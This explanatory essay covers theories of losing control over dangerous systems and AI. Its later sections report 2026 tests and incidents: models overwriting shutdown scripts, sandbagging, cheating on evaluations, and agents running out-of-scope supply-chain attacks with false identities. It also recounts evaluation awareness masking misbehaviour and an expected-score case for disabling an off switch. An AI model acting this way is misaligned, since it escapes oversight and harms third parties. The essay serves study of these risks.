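These five cases cannot show how often dangerous systems fail, because control was lost in all of them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems a serious accident is only a matter of time. He developed the idea from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High-reliability organizations* quotes him as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

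Perrow's theory depends on two properties:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see.
- **Tight coupling** means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and little chance to pause.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up in one department rarely brings down another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures could combine in a way nobody understood until it was too late. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds ways for the system to fail.

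The 2010 crash fits this theory well. Programs that were not individually faulty combined to cause a collapse, which ended when a pause loosened the coupling. Chernobyl fits it only partly. The reactor was complex and tightly coupled, but engineers had known about the flaw in the rods for three years. The IAEA advisers thought that independent review would have exposed the design's defects and, with stricter approval of changes, done much to prevent the accident. Perrow also wanted to restrict recombinant DNA research, but its record since 1984 has been much better than he feared.

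Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that seemed to handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups for people and equipment, and let junior staff halt an operation they thought unsafe. The researchers concluded that a well-run organisation can be much more reliable than the people in it. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that each of these organisations took many years to become this reliable, so a new industry cannot expect to be so from the start.

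Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One difficulty is that reliability and safety are different. A part can work exactly as designed and still cause an accident, as Chernobyl's control rods apparently did when they started to move into the core.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the optimists, since no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war. He then searched military records for near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at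 a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where it had been monitoring a radar station so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a technical fault. If the bomber had hit the station, or if one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, the accident might have looked like an attack. The extra safeguard had created a new danger, as Perrow's theory predicts. Sagan also found that military organisations had often hidden or explained away their mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

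The near misses Sagan describes can also support the optimists, because someone or something stopped every one of them. The theories are generally hard to test against each other, since a follower of Perrow can say that a safe system has not had its accident yet, and the optimists can say that a failed organisation was never highly reliable. The absence of a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even with no accidental nuclear explosion in the 48 years before Sagan's book, the true chance could still have been as high as 6 per cent a year.

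## Theoretical arguments that machines could escape control

The argument that machines might escape human control is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Writing under the name Cellarius, he treated machines as a new kind of life that was evolving much faster than animals or plants, and warned that people were gradually becoming the servants of their machines. Butler later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

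In Butler's account, people kept building better machines because they were useful, and spent more and more of their time tending them. The machines did not plot against anyone. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Butler's comparison of machines with evolution was weaker, because machines multiplied only when people chose to build them. A machine that could copy itself would remove this difference.

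Alan Turing extended the argument to machines that learn. In about 1951 he gave a talk on BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, in which he said that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He argued that since machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In another broadcast, he supposed that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He explained why machines might become able to take control, but not why they would try to.

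### Wiener against Samuel

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, who published a refutation in the same journal that September.

The program gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer.

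Samuel's side of the argument survives in his reply, part of which appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and in views he gave four years later to Gilbert Burck of *Fortune*. Burck (1964) reported them in *Will the computer outwit man?*

| Question | Wiener | Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine go beyond what its designer put into it? | Yes, the checkers program found strategies that nobody had foreseen | No, unless it malfunctions |
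| Where do its aims come from? | From people, who may state them badly | From the programmer, or from rules the programmer wrote |
| What does its speed mean? | People may understand what it is doing too late to stop it | It wins through speed, memory and accuracy, not through any special insight |
| Can it be highly intelligent and still obey? | Not completely | Yes, because people must understand intelligence before they can build it |

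The two men agreed about what the program did. Samuel had not chosen the final weights, but he had written the rule for finding them, so in one sense everything the program did came from him. But for keeping control, it matters whether the programmer can predict what the machine will do, and Samuel's loss to the program showed that he could not.

Samuel replied that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on its having one. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that the magic in such stories is dangerous because it is literal-minded, and that machines could be dangerous in the same way. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles it could not sell, and a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules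 might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He warned that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel also accepted that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions" derived from those of its programmer. He seems not to have noticed how much this weakens his argument, since a machine instructed to reach a goal might derive an intention that its programmer never considered, such as keeping its own power on.

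Wiener's strongest argument was about speed. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake, and warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Samuel told Burck that his program could do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant that the program had no special insight, but the remark also supports Wiener's argument, since nobody can check years of analysis before the next move.

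Wiener drew his point about obedience from slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. Samuel answered that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the machine will have. He admitted one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. But he thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

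Samuel thought it impossible to build capable systems without first understanding how intelligence works, but developers have since done so. Instead of writing down rules for intelligence, they train artificial neural networks by adjusting the connections until the outputs score well. These networks are distant relatives of the Perceptron, a letter-recognising machine that Burck described. They are not copies of a brain, so the odds Samuel gave may still have been fair.

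Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". This was a fair description of the computers of the time but poor evidence about later ones, because no computer in 1981 could have made and carried out a plan to avoid its operators. Samuel thought that recent advances in microchips would have made Wiener more worried.

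### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, added the idea that machines might improve themselves. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

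His better-known version, from 1965, is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

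Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that quotations often omit this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was therefore arguing for building the machine as well as warning about it.

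The third step does not follow from the other two. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better again, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. An explosion requires that the gains do not shrink like this as the work gets harder, which Good assumed.

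### The argument today

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from MIRI, treated Good's explosion as a danger to work on in advance. Others have since put more weight on what an AI system would be trying to do. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become capable enough to get past the limits on them.
2. They will pursue goals over long periods.
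3. Many goals give a system a reason to avoid being stopped.
4. Training may give a system goals that its developers did not intend.
5. People will build and use such systems anyway.

The best-known reply to these arguments is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access.

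**Capability.** Machines have surpassed people at checkers, chess and many kinds of calculation, and there is no obvious reason why human ability should be a limit elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail at complex debugging. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not the same as power, which also depends on access, resources and other people's cooperation. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that a clever program could take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could escape, because escape might require only a security flaw and a rented computer.

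**Long-term goals.** An agent that can work for a week without supervision is worth more to a customer than one that needs a new instruction every minute, so companies have a strong reason to build it. But an agent can work on a long task without caring about the distant future. It might spend a week writing software and have no preference about what happens after delivery, so it would gain little by surviving past the deadline. Developers could also divide long projects among many short-lived systems, though this would be somewhat less convenient.

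The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped whatever its task is, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument. Suppose an agent scores 100 for finishing its task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90. If it can safely disable the switch, its expected score rises to 100, whether the task is curing a disease or filling in tax forms. But if the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of detection, and detection means immediate shutdown, trying lowers the expected score to 80, and the agent does better to leave the switch alone. If the agent gets better at hiding and cuts that chance to 5 per cent, trying gives an expected score of 95 and is again the better choice.

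The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate. He is right that intelligence does not imply ambition, but the agent in the example has no ambition and only pursues a score. A better objection is that instead of pursuing a single score, a trained network may have learned a mixture of habits, including doing what people tell it. Only tests can show how strong those habits are.

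**Unintended goals.** Developers cannot write a goal directly into a neural network, so they reward behaviour and hope the network learns the goal they intended. If they reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to fool the tests, since both earn the same reward as long as the code passes. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understands a request much as a person would, but it can understand what people want without having the goal of doing it.

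Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody would trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, where developers could find and correct its faults. This safeguard works if behaviour in small matters predicts behaviour in large ones, but a system that could distinguish the two might behave well until the stakes were high.

People may use machines despite the risk, since a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that does not. Wiener also worried about complacency, and in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". Burck, however, argued in 1964 that a company which let machines make its decisions would soon lose to smarter competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that adoption is slowest where mistakes could kill people, because of regulation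 and the time organisations need to change.

Slow adoption gives hospitals and power companies time to find faults, but it does not protect against an AI system escaping from its developer's computers, which could happen during training or testing, before any customer uses the system. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about AI's effect on the economy even if an AI system escaped.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. But the premises are not independent, since more capable systems are also more useful, better at long tasks and harder to catch. Even if all five were true, loss of control would not be certain, because people might still find and delete an escaped system. Passive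 loss of control, however, could happen even if no machine ever resisted being stopped.

Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. They agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that an AI with strong general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance.

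### Whether AI research can speed itself up

How fast AI advances depends partly on whether AI can design better AI, as Good expected. Better AI helps researchers find improvements, but the easiest improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues compare these two effects, much as the 1946 calculation compared heating with cooling.

They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if new improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster as a result, and growth gradually slows if they arrive less than 1 per cent faster. This threshold resembles k = 1 in a chain reaction, except that above it the growth rate increases, whereas in a chain reaction with a constant k it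 stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

With some simplification, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r · e · c > 1

The three quantities are:

- r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
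- c is the effect of efficiency on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
- e is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the index.

Since r is 1 and c is 6.5, e must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point, to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that e has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product of r, c and e is about 0.6. If efficiency tripled, the more capable AI would raise research effort a little less than twofold, short of the threefold rise needed to sustain the acceleration.

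They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. A loop with a strength of 0.6, below the threshold of 1, still multiplies the long-run effect of extra human effort or computing power by about two and a half, just as a chain reaction with k below 1 multiplies its starting events.

The 9 per cent figure is the weakest part of the estimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a factor of about four for one of its models. People may misjudge their own productivity, and faster engineers do not speed up a project by the same factor if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish running. Companies have also published almost nothing about how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI.

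The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Unlike the 1946 report, which used deliberately pessimistic values, the estimate uses best guesses, so a modest error in either direction could change the answer.

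Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration soon after it began. If training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the power needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency can only double unless the other step also improves. Research might also run short of data, computers or human judgment. Revenue helps sustain an acceleration, because better AI earns money that buys more computers. The 15 per cent threshold excludes this feedback loop because it is slower.

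Acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding, and slowly at most other work. That would limit its effect on the economy, but the results of finding security flaws are often easy to check too, so AI could become much better at breaking out of a sandbox without becoming much better at running a business. Faster progress is not itself an escape, but it would leave people less time to find dangerous behaviour in one model before the next one arrived.

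### Whether AI has an equivalent of the ignition calculation

The physicists of 1946 could calculate whether fusion would spread because they knew the laws governing how hot air loses energy. The closest equivalent in AI is the fairly steady relation between the computing power used to train a model and its test scores. This relation helps developers predict how capable a model will be, but not whether it will let people switch it off.

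The physicists could also assume the worst case wherever they lacked a measurement. This doesn't work for AI because there is no known limit on what a model can do, so the worst case is always that it defeats every safeguard. In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control, but there is no agreed theory for working out the numbers this calculation needs.

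If each escaped copy of a model makes a new copy every ten days on average, and defenders delete each copy after an average of five days, then k, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 5/10, or 0.5, and the copies die out. If deletion takes twenty days, k is 2 and they spread. But both times depend on what the model and the defenders do. The model might hide better after losing some copies, and the defenders might learn where to look. A value of k measured for one AI model could therefore be wrong as soon as either side changed its methods, whereas a cross-section measured for nitrogen nuclei in one experiment still holds in the next, because nuclei do not react to attempts to stop them.

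## Laboratory tests of AI systems for escape-related abilities and behaviour

An AI system can escape without human help only if it is able to get past the restrictions placed on it and tries to do so. Researchers test ability and behaviour separately. To test ability, they tell a model to do something and see whether it succeeds. To test behaviour, they give the model an opportunity to break a restriction, without asking it to, and count how often it does. Success on an ability test is weak evidence about how a model will behave when it has not been told to act.

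### Self-replication in pieces

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of ability tests called RepliBench in 2025. AISI divided self-replication into stages and built simplified tasks for each. To replicate, a model has to obtain a copy of its weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machine and keep running there. In one task it must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must buy computing time from a cloud company.

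AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and stay there.

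An average over separate tasks can hide how much the weak stages matter. Suppose a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of two early stages and 30 per cent at each of two later ones. Its average is 60 per cent, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is only about 7 per cent. If its success rate at each later stage rose to 90 per cent, the average would rise by half, while the chance of completing all four would rise ninefold, to 66 per cent. A real agent could retry a failed stage, though each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice.

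Scores on ability tests can be too low if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for cases of models reasoning about sandbagging unprompted and found none. But its detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model doing a more complex task, partly because a deliberate failure can look like a mistake. Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

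### Breaking into a hardened network

Hacking ability is relevant to escape because a system might need to break out of one network and into another. In the *Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, after more recent tests, AISI put the doubling time at a few months and falling.

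On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

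AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would do that only about 7 per cent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that one of the usual Windows protections was off. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation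 or evade a capable security team. Zero Energy shows that models can find their own way through unfamiliar defences, but it did not test whether they could stay hidden afterwards, which self-replication would also require.

### Models told to shut down

The best-known behavioural test examines whether models resist being shut down. In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did this by overwriting the shutdown command, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to.

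*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that much more is needed to show that future systems would do so when resisting would cause a catastrophe. Most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also doubts that the experiment is strong evidence about situations where the shutdown request and the reasons for it are both clear.

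Another difficulty is that the models were given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such tests to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two. The paper suggests repeating the shutdown test with a harmless subject. If models ignored a harmless instruction just as often, the results could be explained by how they handle conflicting instructions generally, without supposing that they avoid shutdown in particular.

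Whether a model was confused matters for predicting what models will do elsewhere, because a clearer instruction might fix the confusion, but it matters less to an operator whose shutdown command has just failed. The argument that an agent has a reason to disable its off switch also requires only that the agent pursue its task, so the goal of finishing the maths problems would be enough.

### The supply-chain attacks of September 2026

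A supply-chain attack reaches its target by putting harmful code into software that other people rely on. After models had carried out such attacks on real open-source projects, AISI built a simulation to measure how often they would do so. AISI gave the models a difficult hacking challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if somebody had left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models made up the responses to everything the tested model did, so it could not reach any real system.

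According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs designed to block this kind of activity, so the figures are for the model alone, not the product that customers use.

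The result depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month, gives AISI's first results:

| Instructions about the internet | Runs with out-of-scope attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention whether it was in scope | 60 of 499 | 12 per cent |
| Ruled it out more explicitly | 2 of 500 | 0.4 per cent |

Clearer instructions reduced the rate thirtyfold, but two attacks in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent. Even at the observed rate of 0.4 per cent, a developer that ran 100,000 such sessions would expect 400 attacks. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, which the two older models never did. The only reply was an automated message to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval even after noting that the message was probably automated.

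OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its scope, and the models ranked in the opposite order from AISI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI based its test on one incident, the July 2026 attack on the software-sharing company Hugging Face, and AISI based its test on another kind of attack. Astra may have become better at avoiding attacks like the one on Hugging Face without becoming more careful in general.

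Greater ability could also explain part of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent. The 29.2 per cent counts completed attacks, so it reflects ability as well as behaviour, and a weaker model that tried just as often but failed would have scored lower. Ability is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra.

AISI has a separate test for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would undermine safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. AISI later tested Astra on this set of evaluations and found no unprompted sabotage.

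### What went wrong with ape language

The dessert example is part of a broader criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield and his eleven co-authors, all at AISI, thought this research was repeating the mistakes of an earlier field.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence of real language. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla, Koko, had learned more than 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every session and counted what Nim did. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's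 famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues found four similar weaknesses in the work on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Few people who repeat the story mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
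- **Missing controls.** One study told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and found that they did. This could simply show that models follow instructions.
- **Unclear theory.** Researchers often write a story in which blackmail or sabotage is the easiest way to reach a goal, then count the model's choice as scheming. They do not establish in advance what would distinguish scheming from playing the part they wrote.
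- **Over-reading.** In a study of cheating at chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

They wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously, and they did not conclude that future models were unlikely to scheme. They acknowledged that not every criticism applied to every paper, and that researchers in the field were good at sharing data and code and had begun to use more controls.

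A defender of the early studies could reply that a single example is enough to show that something is possible. Researchers who ran an experiment on insider trading by an AI model claimed only to show that it could happen, and said they were not estimating how often it would happen in practice. Summerfield and colleagues quote this caveat with approval, but point out that people who cite such studies tend to omit the caveats.

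A model that is only playing a role can still do harm. An agent that plays a saboteur while connected to a company's computers can delete the company's files. In 2026 agents attacked real systems that nobody had set up to tempt them, so the behaviour is not confined to invented stories. The criticism that models are only playing a role still limits how far anyone can generalise from a test. If a model acts badly because of cues in a story, its rate of bad behaviour in that story is a poor guide to its rate elsewhere.

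The newer tests meet some of the objections by using the kinds of counts and comparisons Terrace introduced. AISI's simulation compared several models, and its first results came from about 500 runs with each version of the instructions. Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, and found false labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It found none in 20,000 control runs, in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. But the thirtyfold drop in AISI's simulation also supports a milder reading of Astra's behaviour, that vague instructions led to many of the attacks.

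### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make its developers overconfident, just as a speed check with a marked police car underestimates how fast people drive because drivers slow down when they see it.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. These figures exclude any cases in which a model recognises that it is being evaluated but does not mention it.

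The effect on a measured rate depends on which tests a model recognises. If it recognises a share a of them, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate m in the others, then

measured rate = (1 − a) · m

If a model recognises a random half of its tests and behaves well in those, its true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured one. That would raise Apollo's 0.17 per cent to 0.34, which is still low. But recognition may not be random, because the most tempting situations are often the most artificial. If a model recognised all of those, its measured rate could be zero even if it would misbehave in a real one. Apollo concluded that its low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the high level of evaluation awareness and only three days of testing.

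Evaluation awareness can also make alarming results less reliable. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated, the 29.2 per cent would be much weaker evidence about real networks. According to AISI, this should not be too reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits. A model that is careless in simulations is therefore dangerous if it cannot reliably distinguish them from real systems.

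Researchers disagree about how to describe what these models do. "Language models often know when they are being evaluated" reported a study that asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues objected to the word "know". A program can learn to tell photographs of rooms from photographs of fields without knowing where its own computer is. The objection is fair, but an agent can behave differently in tests without self-knowledge if it responds to features that distinguish tests from real use.

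Hiding those features is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by basing them on 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final step for these tasks, while another AI model simulated the computer's responses. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, Astra found a secret access key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read messages without asking. When another AI model was asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones,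 it chose the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, but much less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of ordinary behaviour than an invented story provides, although Sol judged the realism and OpenAI was assessing its own product. Ordinary office tasks also offer few opportunities to escape, so good behaviour in them is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had one.

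### How quickly the results go out of date

The biologists who fed mice bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could keep the important conditions constant, and mice do not recognise an experiment and change their behaviour. A laboratory that grows the same strain today can still rely on much of what the biologists learned in 1979.

AI researchers can control some conditions more precisely than biologists can, and they can usually afford to repeat a test more times. They can start every run from an identical copy of the model, change a single sentence of its instructions, and run the test again 500 times. But the model's weights are only part of the system that people use. Results can also change with the tools the model has, the computing time it may use, and the safeguards around it. AISI tested Astra before its release, and Apollo tested a near-final version, so customers may not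 receive exactly what the researchers examined, even if the model has the same name.

Test results for one model do not show what its successors will do. AISI published its tests of GPT-5.5's hacking ability in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in the later simulation, but by September at least one of its successors had. Ability also changed between models, as Astra solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their hacking risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

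Researchers can rerun an existing test on a new model within days, but a harder test takes longer to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and one of the two models that solved it had been available since September.

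## AI agents that left their permitted limits in 2026

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their permitted limits on live systems as well as in simulations. Several of the live systems belonged to organisations that had no part in the work. In the largest known case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the attack and its response. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them are from METR and one is from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information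 from their report.

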